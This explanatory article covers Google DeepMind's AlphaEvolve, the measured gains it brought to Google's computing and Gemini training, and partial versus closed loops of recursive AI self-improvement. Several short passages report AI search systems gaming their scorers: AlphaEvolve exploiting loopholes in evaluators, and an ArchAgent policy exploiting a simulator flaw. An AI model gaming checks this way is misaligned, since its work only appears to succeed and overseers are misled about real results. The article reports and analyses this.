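# How Google DeepMind presents self-improving AI and AI-accelerated science

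## Background: Google DeepMind and the idea of AI that improves AI

Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It develops Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and systems for science such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In recent years it has also presented some of its systems as tools for building AI. This relates to an old idea called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI.

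Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to advance science. Hassabis recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group that dated from 2011. DeepMind was known for programs that learned to play Atari games, and later Go, by trial and error. Brain had invented the Transformer in 2017, a neural network design that, by Google DeepMind's own account, underpins almost all large language models. The laboratory's later work on AI that improves AI draws on both traditions, using a language model to write proposals and trial and error to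 select the good ones.

### Who speaks for the laboratory

Hassabis ran the merged laboratory as chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that he was giving up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google DeepMind no longer has a separate chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), although news reports often call Kavukcuoglu its chief.

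Hassabis's stated reason was that AGI (defined below) felt close and he wanted time for the big picture. Three engineers who spoke anonymously for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and the laboratory losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The change also came while Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next flagship model, was months late. That pressure seems worth keeping in mind when a Google executive talks about how fast the laboratory is moving.

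Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Discovery Loop, which has Google as an investor, aims to automate machine-learning research and plans to begin with its own AI designs. It is a direct attempt to build AI that improves AI, but Dean no longer speaks for Google DeepMind.

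The date of a statement by Hassabis matters because he ran the laboratory only until 5 August 2026. He has since been a senior adviser with a wide brief, and Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for how Google builds Gemini.

### Models, training and chips

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce text one small piece at a time. Training sets these weights. The model predicts the next piece of some text, and a training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After this has been repeated over trillions of pieces of text, the model can write prose and computer code. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems that a computer can check.

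Nearly all of this work consists of a few arithmetical operations, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). A kernel is a small, heavily used program that performs one such operation on a chip. The chip may be a tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs for itself. Scientific American describes the TPU as a specialised microchip for training neural networks. The training stack consists of the chips, the kernels, the schedulers that assign jobs to machines, and the software that connects them.

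A kernel is an attractive target for an AI system because it is short and easy to test, and it runs an enormous number of times. But the whole program usually speeds up much less than the kernel does. If a kernel takes up a tenth of a training run, cutting its running time by 20 per cent makes the run 2 per cent shorter.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability. Neither term has an agreed definition, and a forecast of AGI means little without knowing what the forecaster would count as AGI. The standard for ASI can be very demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, compares ASI with large organisations of people rather than with one brilliant individual.

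### Partial loops and closed loops

The classic argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at every such activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. The argument does not apply unchanged to present-day laboratories, because they are starting with systems that do some of the work of AI development well and some of it badly or not at all.

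AI can improve AI in a partial loop or a closed loop. In a partial loop, AI improves some part of the development process while people choose the goals and approve the results. Similarly, a machinist might use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, but still decide what to build and measure the result. In a closed loop, AI carries out the whole cycle of building its successor without people. The equivalent would be a lathe that, on its own, measures its errors, designs, builds and tests a better lathe, and starts the new machine on the next round.

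Neither case requires a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and proposes the test that improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. A laboratory can hand more and more work to AI without meeting this test. The term "self-improvement" is used too loosely to show whether the test is met. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds it applied to models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, systems that conduct AI research, and models that revise an answer before giving it, which may improve the answer but does not improve the model.

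Within AI research, an AI agent can produce a faster kernel without making the process that found it any more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reserves the term "recursive" for work that applies the research process to itself. This is perhaps a little strict, since a faster kernel can lead to a better model, which can do better research. But that route has several steps, and the gain can shrink at each of them.

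How much it shrinks matters a great deal, and a toy calculation shows why. Suppose that one unit of improvement in AI makes research productive enough to yield g extra units in the next round, and that the same holds for every round after it. The total is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

With g = 0.2, the extra rounds add 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, and the total never exceeds 1.25 times the original gain. At g = 1, each round contributes as much as the one before, and above 1 the contributions grow. Real research is more complicated, and the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay before an improvement increases research ability and the tendency of each further advance to be harder than the last. It treats "closure" as a matter of degree, so a research system can be highly closed with many people still in it, provided that they evaluate and absorb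 the AI's contributions efficiently. A partial loop could therefore be powerful, and keeping people in the process does not by itself keep g small.

These differences explain some statements that look contradictory. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing. In November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper defined the term as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both reports can be right, because that definition describes a partial loop, while Axios meant something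 close to a closed one.

### AlphaGo Zero and the use of exact rules

DeepMind built a system that generated its own training data long before language models could write useful code. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned the board game Go without studying any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how a neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. A search program then used the network to explore 1,600 simulated lines of play, and the resulting move preferences, π, were usually much stronger than the network's own. Once the game had a winner, z (+1 or −1), training adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learned to predict the winner better and to choose, without searching,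 the moves that the search had found. The improved network then made the next search stronger. A new version was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current best. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. This method was possible because Go has exact rules, which the program could use to work out the position after any move and to score millions of finished games instantly without a human judge. The team still had to train with a stricter scoring system than people use, because human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory.

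Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program had become "its own teacher". That describes how it learned to play, but people did most of the work of improving its design. Silver and colleagues tested two of their design choices separately. Switching to a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. These gains were very large, since a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning, and no amount of self-play would have produced them. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University raised the same objection at the time, in an interview for *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter* (Le Roux, 2017). "The clever insights making Zero better was due to humans," he said, adding that the time to start worrying would be when software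 began to supply them.

AI research has no equivalent of the rules of Go. A full training run is expensive and slow, no single score measures how good a model is, and a research idea may prove valuable only years later, in combination with others. Some parts of the work can be scored, however. For example, a kernel can be checked for correct output and timed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on parts like these. It uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

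### Kinds of evidence

The case that Google DeepMind's systems speed up science or AI development rests on several kinds of evidence. Engineers have measured what happens when AI-written code runs in Google's data centres. Mathematicians have tried the systems on open problems, and outside researchers have checked whether the results were new and whether cheaper methods could match them. Some results come with a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Biologists have run laboratory tests of hypotheses from the AI co-scientist, Google's multi-agent system for proposing and ranking scientific ideas. Researchers have also studied in theory how far self-improvement could go, and the company has audited how much AI has changed its own research. Its leaders have made forecasts and public statements, which are evidence of what well-informed people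 with a commercial interest believe.

For each of these, we should ask whether it shows faster science, faster AI development, or a loop that feeds itself. A formal proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem is true, but it may have no bearing on how quickly anyone builds the next Gemini. A faster kernel in a live training run is direct evidence about AI development, but a single saving is only one round of the sum above and leaves g unknown. To show a self-feeding loop, we would have to trace the gain through at least one full turn, from a better model to more productive research to a successor that is better because of that research. We would also have to separate that contribution from those of extra chips, money and human ideas.

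## How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*. In it, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that a human defines what to achieve and the system figures out how. Gemini's weights stay fixed during the search, so all the progress builds up in a database of programs.

### One turn of the loop

The user must supply a starting program and an evaluator. Special comments in the program mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The program has to run, but it can be very crude, with functions that return a constant. The evaluator is a function, h, that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the task is to find a large graph with some property, h runs the program to build a graph, checks that it has the property and returns its size.

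Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a "parent" program from its database, along with other programs for inspiration. In the example, the parent's network labels 86.2 per cent of images correctly and an earlier program's network manages 79.6 per cent.
2. It builds a prompt from the code of these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background material from the user.
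3. Gemini replies with an edit. Here it doubles the network from three blocks of layers to six and adds a penalty on large weights. The edit consists of passages to find and passages to put in their place, so Gemini can change a few lines of a long file without rewriting the rest.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator trains the new network and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and a later turn may pick it as a parent.

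Many turns run at once, because the designers wanted to test as many ideas as possible within a given computing budget. Improvements can also build on each other. One of the white paper's programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices came from 15 successive edits.

AlphaEvolve can write a program that searches for an answer instead of producing it directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used it this way in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. This makes good use of the language model, Gemini, because a single call can start a search through millions of candidates. Each call is slow and expensive compared with an ordinary calculation.

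### How the search avoids getting stuck

A search that only edits its best program tends to get stuck, because edits to a lower-scoring program may eventually lead to a much better one. AlphaEvolve's database therefore uses ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type, so an unusual program can be kept despite a mediocre score. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. The white paper gives little detail on how AlphaEvolve combines them.

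Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even on the one measure the user cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives Gemini a wider range of examples to work from.

The first version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced many proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the more capable one, occasionally produced better ones. Gemini also writes some of the instructions in the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database, much as it evolves programs. This is probably the closest AlphaEvolve comes to improving itself during a run, although only the wording of its prompts changes.

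To save computing time, the user can set up tests in stages. A new program is run on small, easy tests first and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. A full test can take a lot of computing, and Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to test a single program.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. With FunSearch, the researchers wrote most of the program and the language model evolved one crucial function inside it. One problem was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The fixed code added points one at a time, in order of the priority that the evolved function gave them.

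FunSearch prompted the model with two earlier versions of the function, in order of score, and had it write the next version. It kept its programs in separate groups called islands. From time to time it cleared the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island. The researchers needed about a million samples, so they chose Codey, a Google model for writing code, for its speed.

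Novikov and colleagues compare the typical use of the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
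| Scores | One | One or more |
| Effect of a larger model | No benefit | Better results |

The last row matters most for self-improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results did not depend much on the language model, as long as it had trained on enough code, so progress in language models would have done little for FunSearch. With AlphaEvolve, a better Gemini finds better programs, and some of those programs can make the next Gemini cheaper to train. Any self-improvement loop needs better models to find better programs. Otherwise, cheaper training could still help produce a better model, but that model would be no better at finding further savings.

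### What happens when parts are removed

Novikov and colleagues tested their design with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The two test tasks were finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping.

On the matrix task, they made five changes, one at a time:

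- They removed evolution, so that Gemini received the same starting program every time.
- They removed the background information from the prompt.
- They stopped the prompts from evolving.
- They let AlphaEvolve change only one function (the one that measures error) instead of the whole file.
- They used a single small model instead of the mix of small and large ones.

On the kissing number problem, Google DeepMind removed only evolution and background information from AlphaEvolve. Every removal worsened the average result across three runs with different random seeds.

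This evidence is useful but fairly thin, since both tasks are mathematical and three runs is not many. Novikov and colleagues also compared evolution only with no evolution, which leaves open whether AlphaEvolve needs such an elaborate database. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) give some reason to doubt that it does. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, they found that simply showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems.

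Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, so it was much better value, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. However, runs that used only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas added variety.

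How much a better model helps therefore seems to depend on how much computation each test takes. If a test takes seconds, a weaker model can make up for its worse ideas by trying more of them. If every test means training a neural network, halving the number of tests could easily save more money than the better model costs. A lot of AI research requires such tests, so a stronger Gemini may help more there than it did on the simple inequality problem, but neither group measured the trade-off for that kind of research.

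Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's gains for its own infrastructure and base models as moderate, and wrote that the feedback loops for improving its next version took months. They suggested training future Gemini models to do on their own what current ones can do only with AlphaEvolve's help. This would give the models themselves some of the benefit of each search, and would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too.

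### The need for an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve's main limitation, according to Novikov and colleagues, is that it works only on problems with an automatic evaluator. That rules out tasks that need experiments by hand, including much of natural science. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, likewise says that AlphaEvolve cannot search for a solution if a person has to judge each one.

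An expert can partly get around this problem by comparing pairs of sample solutions and picking the better one each time. A statistical model fitted to those choices can then score solutions. But the guide warns against using a language model's raw judgement as the live score, because it is slow and noisy, and the search quickly finds solutions that exploit its flaws.

Even an automatic score can guide the search poorly. Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives no credit for a near miss. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it rose as the cylinders got closer.

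The score also has to be hard to cheat. In some experiments, AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For instance, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by checking a limited number of points, the search may find a function that is negative between them. Google Cloud advises customers to make correctness a strict pass-or-fail test, so that a program can't make up for a wrong answer by running fast.

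A system like AlphaEvolve is best suited to parts of AI development where results are easy to score. Kernels are ideal, and a rule for assigning jobs to machines is also suitable because engineers can replay past workloads in a simulator. The overall quality of a frontier model is much harder to score. Researchers can test ideas on small models instead of repeating full training runs, but they have to find out whether the gains carry over to large ones.

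*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related problem that Google DeepMind researchers had when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In a small search, results on data held back from the search lagged behind the scores it was optimising. The researchers had to work out why before starting a larger run.

Setting up a good problem can take a lot of human work, though estimates differ. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which problem statements and scores led to valid solutions. Experience may explain part of the difference, since one of Georgiev's co-authors had helped build AlphaEvolve and the group got better at prompting with practice.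 Georgiev's group also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

### Changes since 2025

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made it generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google runs the models, the program database and the software that builds prompts. Customers write the evaluator and run it on machines of their choice.

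Some customers use AlphaEvolve to improve their own AI systems. Klarna, a payments company, reported in Google's announcement that it had doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, described what amounts to a partial loop: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

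The system can now handle larger programs. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends a limit of 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code, up from the hundreds of lines in the white paper. An experiment can last up to seven days and work on 30 programs at a time. If each test takes ten minutes, the longest Google Cloud recommends, an experiment can test about 30,000 programs, compared with about 5,000 if each test takes an hour.

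AlphaEvolve experiments on Google Cloud used Gemini 2.5 Flash by default until the end of June 2026, then Gemini 3.5 Flash, then Gemini 3.8 Flash from 29 September and Gemini 4 Argon from 26 October. Customers can also choose their own model or combine two. This lets AlphaEvolve benefit from each new Gemini model without a change to its design. Running the same problems on each of these models would be a good way to measure how much a better Gemini improves the search.

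AI can also do some of the work of setting up a search. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes add-ons that let a coding assistant design an experiment, run it and put the best code back into the user's project. The add-ons currently work only with Python, and Google has tested them on only one block of code at a time. One example supplied with AlphaEvolve searches for better settings for fine-tuning Gemma, a smaller Google language model.

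## What AlphaEvolve changed in Google's own computing and Gemini's training

Google had been running code that AlphaEvolve wrote in its data centres for more than a year when it announced the system in May 2025. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's work on four parts of Google's own computing: a rule for assigning jobs to machines, a kernel that helps train Gemini, a circuit in a TPU, and a kernel that a finished model uses when it runs on GPUs (graphics processing units, another kind of chip that AI models run on). Only the training kernel directly speeds up making the next Gemini.

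### Assigning jobs to machines

Borg, the software that manages Google's computer clusters, picks a machine for each job. Every job needs both processor capacity and memory. When a machine runs out of one, whatever it has left of the other is stranded, because no further job can use it.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg already used and evolved a new one. The rule scores each machine that has room for the job, and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it weighs some other objectives too. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The new rule is

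score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first part, c + m, is small when the job fits easily, so the rule tends to pick machines with room to spare. The two ratios add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise. A bad mismatch between c and m outweighs the first part, because c + m can never exceed 2 but the ratios have no upper limit.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c = m = 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 8 cores and 80 gigabytes free, so c = 0.5, m = 0.1 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule selects A, even though B has far more free memory. A second identical job would fill A exactly. On B, two such jobs would use all the cores and strand 64 gigabytes of memory.

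During the search, a simulator scored each candidate rule on past workloads from Google's data centres. The team then tested the best rule on recent workloads that weren't used in the search. It beat the existing rule, so Google rolled it out to all its machines. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

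Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better than deep reinforcement learning, an alternative in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They also write that engineers could read the rule, debug it and predict what it would do. This matters because the whole company depends on the software.

This is probably the best-supported of the four results, since it passed a test on unseen data and then worked in live use. It isn't specific to AI, though, because the formula deals with processors and memory in general and the recovered capacity can go to any kind of job.

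### The kernel that helps to train Gemini

The result most directly relevant to self-improvement concerns a kernel for multiplying matrices. The matrices are too big for a chip's fast memory, so the kernel splits the work into smaller blocks, or tiles. Large tiles let the chip do more arithmetic on each piece of data it loads, but they may not fit in that memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory, the neighbouring operations and how the compiler turns source code into instructions for the chip.

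Engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. They could use a program to try many sizes for a particular matrix shape, but they had to repeat the search whenever the shape changed, which interrupted research. Or an expert could write a general rule, which required a deep understanding of both the kernel and the chip. AlphaEvolve's task was to write a better general rule.

The team collected the matrix shapes that people were using with this kernel. AlphaEvolve used half of them to develop a new rule, scoring candidates by the kernel's running time on real TPUs, and the team kept the other half to test the rule on new shapes. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the expert's rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Google put the rule into production.

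Making the kernel 23 per cent faster cut training time by only 1 per cent because the kernel originally took up only about 5 per cent of that time. If "23 per cent faster" means that the kernel takes 23 per cent less time, its original share was 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3 per cent. If it means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its time fell by about 19 per cent and its original share was about 5.3 per cent. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5 per cent of training time.

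This 1 per cent saving came from the tiling rule, which changes how the chip divides up the multiplication without changing the mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, wrongly attributed it to another AlphaEvolve discovery, ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications.

### A TPU circuit and an attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also worked on an arithmetic circuit, already heavily optimised by engineers, in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The aim was to make the circuit smaller and reduce its power use without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming chip.

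However, the software that turns such a description into a physical circuit independently made the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. Novikov and colleagues present the result as a sign that AlphaEvolve can help early in the design process. That seems fair, but it is hard to credit AlphaEvolve with a better TPU on this evidence. They give no figure for the area or power saved.

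The last of the four was FlashAttention, a widely used kernel. It computes attention, the step in which a Transformer calculates how much each piece of its input matters to the others. Google's compiler translates the kernel into a series of intermediate forms, which engineers normally read only when debugging, and AlphaEvolve edited this intermediate code directly. For one configuration of an important model, it made the kernel 32 per cent faster and the code around it 15 per cent faster. An automatic test compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

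This kernel was for inference (running a finished model), so speeding it up makes answers cheaper but does not speed up training. Novikov and colleagues report that Google deployed the scheduling and tiling rules, but do not report that it deployed this kernel.

People had to check the circuit and the attention code because AlphaEvolve had rewritten the parts that do the computing. The scheduling and tiling rules carried less risk because they only select among valid options, so a bad choice wastes time or capacity but can't produce a wrong answer. Writing such rules is a good use for an AI system that makes mistakes. The lower risk also suggests that AI can take over some kinds of optimisation with much less human checking than others.

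### What a 1 per cent saving adds up to

Small savings can compound. Suppose each generation of Gemini finds a way to cut the training time of the next by 1 per cent. After n generations, training takes 0.99ⁿ of the original time, so ten generations save 9.6 per cent. Halving the training time takes about 69 generations, or about 17 years if each cycle lasts three months.

The result depends heavily on the saving per cycle. If each cycle saved 5 per cent, training time would halve in 14 cycles, or three and a half years at the same pace. AlphaEvolve might save that much per cycle by working on many kernels at once. But if every part of training sped up as much as this one kernel did, one pass over the whole system would save only about 19 to 23 per cent. The next pass would start from better code, which would probably be harder to improve.

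This sum also doesn't amount to recursive self-improvement yet, since human engineers who saved 1 per cent each time would produce the same curve. Novikov and colleagues don't report trying to measure whether the saving led to a better model that then found better kernels, and such a small effect would be very hard to detect.

### How Google describes the loop

The white paper describes the work on the training kernel as a new kind of development, in which Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, "optimizes its own training process". In the launch announcement, Novikov and colleagues likewise write that AlphaEvolve has made training more efficient for the models "underlying AlphaEvolve itself".

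Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because a model can't speed up a training run that has already finished. One Gemini model helps to find a rule, and later models train faster because of it. The white paper's closing discussion is more careful and refers to "(future versions of)" AlphaEvolve's base models. In it, the team also calls the gains moderate and puts the feedback loops "on the order of months". The striking phrase is much easier to quote, but both it and the modest assessment accurately describe a partial loop.

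The two documents also differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved. According to the white paper, optimising the kernel went from several months of dedicated work to days of automated experiments, but according to the announcement, dated two days earlier, it went from weeks to days. Going from three months to five days, for example, would be a speedup of about 18 times, while going from three weeks to five days would be a speedup of about 4 times. Neither document gives the number of engineers involved or the time they spent setting up the search, so the true ratio could be lower than either.

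### The 2026 update

In May 2026, a year after the launch, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had gone from pilot tests to being a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google now used it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it had found better cache replacement policies, which had taken months of intensive human effort before. It had also improved Google's Spanner database and the compilers that build the company's software.

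Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said in the update that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon of the next TPUs. He may have meant a different circuit from the one edited in 2025, because that edit was simple and other tools also caught it. The update gives no measurements for the design, so readers can't tell how much it improved the chip.

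The cache claim is easier to check. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a replacement policy is the rule for what to discard when it is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on AlphaEvolve that designs such policies, and its results match the claim in the update. In simulations using public records of Google workloads, a policy that the system found in two days made a four-core processor 8.2 per cent faster than a standard policy did. The best earlier policy made it 2.9 per cent faster.

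The "months" in this comparison is an estimate, because nobody timed a human designer on the same problem. Gupta and colleagues made a more careful comparison on an older set of test programs that experts had studied for years. ArchAgent took 18 days to beat the best human policy on those programs by about one percentage point. The designers of the earlier policies estimated how long their own work had taken, and by those estimates ArchAgent was 3 to 5 times as fast, which is a substantial speedup but much smaller than going from months to two days.

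All of this happened in a simulator. People still had to check that the final policies were practical to build in hardware and work out why they performed well. An early policy seemed to beat the best human design by 3 to 4 per cent, but it had exploited a flaw in the simulator that made some data vanish instead of being written to memory.

The compiler claim also looks weaker on closer inspection. According to the update, AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that shrank software by nearly 9 per cent. The figure seems to come from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for when to inline functions. Inlining copies a function's code into the places that call it, which can make a program larger or smaller. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79 per cent compared with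 the compiler's standard hand-written rule. But Google was already using a neural network for this decision, which achieved 8.52 per cent, so the new rule improved on Google's existing method by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Another advantage of the new rule over the neural network is that engineers can read it. It has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written rule, although the hand-written rule also has to serve other goals.

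*Magellan* contains a more interesting result on self-improvement, in which a newer model built on an older one's work and got further than either had alone. Chen and colleagues also looked for an inlining rule that would make programs run faster, which is harder because the measurements are noisy and resource-intensive. When each model started from nothing, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at a rule 2.4 per cent worse than the hand-tuned one, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat the hand-tuned rule after about a week. When Gemini 3 Pro started from the older model's best attempt, it ended up with a rule 0.61 per cent better than the hand-tuned one. The gain is tiny and the combined run had the benefit of extra search, but a self-improvement loop would need to repeat this kind of step many times.

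The same group worked on splitting a model's calculations across many TPUs, a problem closer to AI training. After a week, AlphaEvolve's method did about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Other people still had to integrate such methods into Google's compiler for AI models.

The update reports a 20 per cent fall in Spanner's write amplification, the amount of data the system writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to save. Spanner writes the same data more than once because it stores new data in files that it later merges. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging. The update doesn't describe the test or the workload, but the claim is plausible because similar methods have worked on open-source software. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026), researchers evolved a rule for what PostgreSQL, a free database system, should keep in memory, and it beat the best earlier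 rule on a standard benchmark.

Google's language about self-improvement became broader in 2026, even though the newer examples are mostly further from Gemini's training. The update ends with a prediction that algorithms able to "learn, evolve and optimize themselves" will drive the next breakthroughs. In *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, Pushmeet Kohli and Amin Vahdat write of bringing "self-improving algorithms" to more real-world challenges. They are the chief scientist and chief technologist of Google Cloud, which sells AlphaEvolve. Customers have used similar language. James Proud, the head of the chip-making company Substrate, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that AlphaEvolve had shown the potential of AI models "to design their future selves".

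The cache, database and compiler rules do not improve themselves once in use, though. Each stays the same until someone runs another search.

### Lower costs and faster engineering

Almost all the evidence comes from Google. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the launch soon afterwards in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He called the infrastructure gains impressive but wrote that Google had published too little to evaluate them in depth. He asked for the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind each of AlphaEvolve's results, including the failures. Failures matter because a company that tries fifty problems will look more successful if it reports only the best four. Still, Google has little reason to mislead itself about its data centres' capacity, and it put the scheduling and tiling results into production.

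A sceptic can accept every number and still think that these results have little to do with AI improving AI. Companies have long used computers to make computers more efficient, and programs that tune kernels automatically existed well before language models. The gains are also mostly one-off. The scheduling rule continues to recover 0.7 per cent of capacity, but that share doesn't grow each year. And if Gemini trains 1 per cent faster and Google changes nothing else, Google gets the same model slightly sooner, not a more capable one.

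However, these were some of the hardest places to find any improvement, because expert engineers had worked on them for years with a strong financial incentive to find every saving. AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose system, still beat them using models that are now several generations old. The *Magellan* result suggests that newer models can get past points where older ones stalled. At Google's scale, even small percentage gains are worth a lot of money, and they free up chips for more experiments.

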